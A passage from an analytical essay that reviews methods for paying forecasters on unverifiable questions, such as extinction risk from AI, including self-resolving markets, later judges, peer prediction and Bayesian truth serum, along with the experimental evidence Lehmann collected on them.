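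Honest trading can also lose money when the market is divided. Suppose a trader puts the risk at 10 percent, finds the market at 1 percent and expects sceptics to return it to 1 percent if she raises it. Raising it to 10 percent would cost her about $7. She might reasonably not trade, and later traders wouldn't learn her estimate. If both camps trade honestly, the settlement depends partly on which camp the last trader belongs to. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would make the result less random but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

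They had not tested their market on people and called for others to do so. Lehmann describes two older experiments with simpler self-settling markets, in which traders' holdings paid out at the market's own price. In Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment (2020), participants privately drew balls from an urn and traded on the share of black balls. The self-settling markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so few participants passed the comprehension check that many may not have known which kind they were in. Slamka and colleagues (2012) divided 78 people among four kinds of market. The three self-settling kinds did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

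Self-resolving markets are best suited to cases where each person has separate evidence about a fact, as when people draw balls from an urn. Even clear success in an urn experiment wouldn't show that these markets work when participants share most of their evidence and disagree about what it means.

### Payment by a later judge

An organiser can also pay forecasters for predicting what a particular person will conclude after studying the question. In one exploratory experiment, the judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for fact-checking books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes making a first guess about each. Forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research.

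She had six hours and judged eight of the ten claims, drawn at random. Forecasters didn't know which claims she would draw, so they had a reason to work on all of them. An organiser could therefore ask a hundred questions and pay for only ten verdicts.

The combined forecast of 19 people recruited mainly through effective altruism events and forecasting sites was about as accurate, on average, as giving a 70 percent probability to something that turns out to be true. The researcher's own first guesses, and the forecasts of a group of online crowdworkers, were about as accurate as giving it 5 percent. So at least some forecasters could predict what her research would conclude.

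The result makes the method look a little better than it should. Before judging, she read the forecasters' sources and arguments with their opinions removed, and this may have drawn her toward their conclusions. The crowdworkers were also at a disadvantage because nobody had told them who the judge would be. The 19 forecasters' time cost about 20 percent more than asking her directly.

A judge is useful when more research brings her closer to the truth. That is plausible for a claim about eighteenth-century British law, but much less so for one about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, two months of reading and debate barely changed the sceptics' median estimate. Forecasters who had to predict such a judge's estimate would have reason to find out which camp she belonged to and ignore everything else.

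Choosing the judge at random from both camps wouldn't help much. Suppose half the possible judges would give the sceptics' final median, 0.12 percent, and half the worried experts' 20 percent. Under a Brier-style payment, a forecaster does best to report the average verdict she expects, about 10 percent. Everyone could therefore submit that number even if hardly anyone in either camp believed it.

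The organiser could instead give the judge more evidence by waiting. She might ask forecasters today to predict what a panel will say in 2036 about the chance of extinction by 2100, but she can pay them only if people are still alive in 2036. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent by 2100, including 4 percent before 2036. Even if the forecaster expects the panel to be right on average, her best answer is the risk given survival to 2036, which is 6/96, or 6.25 percent. A longer wait gives the panel more evidence, but the forecast she is paid for then leaves out more of the risk.

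### Most trials test a promise that honesty pays

Gao and colleagues (2014) were the first to test peer prediction on people, in an experiment Lehmann describes. Participants from MTurk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, played a simple version of it for many rounds. Each received one of two private signals, made one of two reports, and could see what every combination of reports would pay. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Players who were paid a fixed amount per round instead were more truthful.

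In this game, paying for answers made them worse. Cheating was easy because players could see all the payments and learn from round to round. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to repeat a signal they had been given. A forecaster answering once about extinction would have less opportunity to coordinate, but she could still expect others to choose a well-known number and give the same number herself, as under reciprocal scoring.

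Trials of Bayesian truth serum look more encouraging, but Lehmann argues that most of them don't test the formula. The researchers use what he calls the intimidation method, telling respondents that honesty will earn them the most without explaining the calculation. If respondents believe this claim, they will behave the same way whether the organiser uses Prelec's formula, another one or none.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying respondents a small bonus for each item they said they recognised led them to claim more of the invented ones, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers also told them that truthful answers paid best. In another experiment, respondents who had to hand over the money donated 44 percent of their earnings. Those who were only asked what they would donate said 77 percent,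 or 47 percent if they were told that truthful answers paid best.

Frank and colleagues (2017) had people flip coins and roll dice and report the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. One group read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, and that the top third of scorers would win 50 cents. This group exaggerated less than a control group. Also showing people their score after each report made little further difference, so most of the improvement came from the statement. Lehmann adds that the task is a poor fit for truth serum, because everyone already knows how coins and dice behave, and a respondent learns nothing about other people's results from her own.

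The 50-cent prize creates a separate problem because only the top third of scorers win it. Respondents should therefore try to finish in the top third, and the best answers for doing so may differ from those that give the best average score. Lehmann finds prizes of this kind in most of the studies he reviews.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the rule itself. Respondents saw their scores after each answer, but nobody told them that honest answers would score better. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer invented names, so they may have learned from the scores. This is evidence that people can respond to truth serum without understanding it, but it comes from one experiment where the honest answer was easy to give, because people know whether they recognise a name. Forecasters often don't know what they think the probability of extinction is until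 they have worked on it, and they can't learn from many rounds of feedback if the organiser asks only a few questions.

The promise of a reward can also have unpredictable effects on harder questions. Schoenegger (2023) used the intimidation method in a philosophy survey and found that it significantly changed answers to four of seven questions. A follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), published before the first study's journal issue, asked different questions and found no effect. Neither result shows whether the method made answers more honest, because no one can check them.

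### Effort, and the missing evidence on rare events

For extinction forecasts, it matters more whether these methods make people work harder. Participants in a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tried to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box only after completing an unpaid chore. The researchers paid one group through peer betting, in which people in effect bet on how many others will choose the same answer. They explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy.

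Lehmann reports that the peer-betting group did more chores than people who received no incentive, but fewer than those paid for choosing the right box. People who did more chores also answered more accurately. This is better evidence than most truth-serum trials offer, because participants were responding to the payments rather than to a promise. But the marbles gave participants independent evidence about a fact the researchers knew. In a second study, peer betting raised admissions of breaking infection rules by 10 percent but left respondents less sure that they understood the survey. A 2025 study of the Bayesian market, a very similar method, found no effect on truthfulness.

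None of these 2025 trials concerned rare or long-range events. Atanasov and colleagues published a trial of low-probability forecasts that year, but it tested proxy scoring, not peer prediction or truth serum. Mandal and colleagues (2020) set out to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting with participants from MTurk, but every group did worse on average than random guessing. They also compared participants with averaged answers from an earlier tournament whose forecasters had been paid for accuracy, so the participants weren't really predicting one another. The energy-price study by Zhou and colleagues asked experts about the distant future, but it didn't measure the accuracy of even the short-range forecasts.

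Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak for him to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, since an incentive can't guide people who don't understand it, and researchers who avoid explaining a rule can't find out whether it works. He also thinks organisers should compare each method with simply asking people what they believe, which often works well and needs no explanation.

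Telling forecasters that honesty pays is simpler, and Lehmann thinks the evidence that this affects their answers is fairly strong. But it is true only if everyone else answers honestly and the rule's other assumptions hold. An organiser who told both camps on AI risk that honesty pays would have good reason to doubt it, and forecasters who discovered this might not trust her next instructions.
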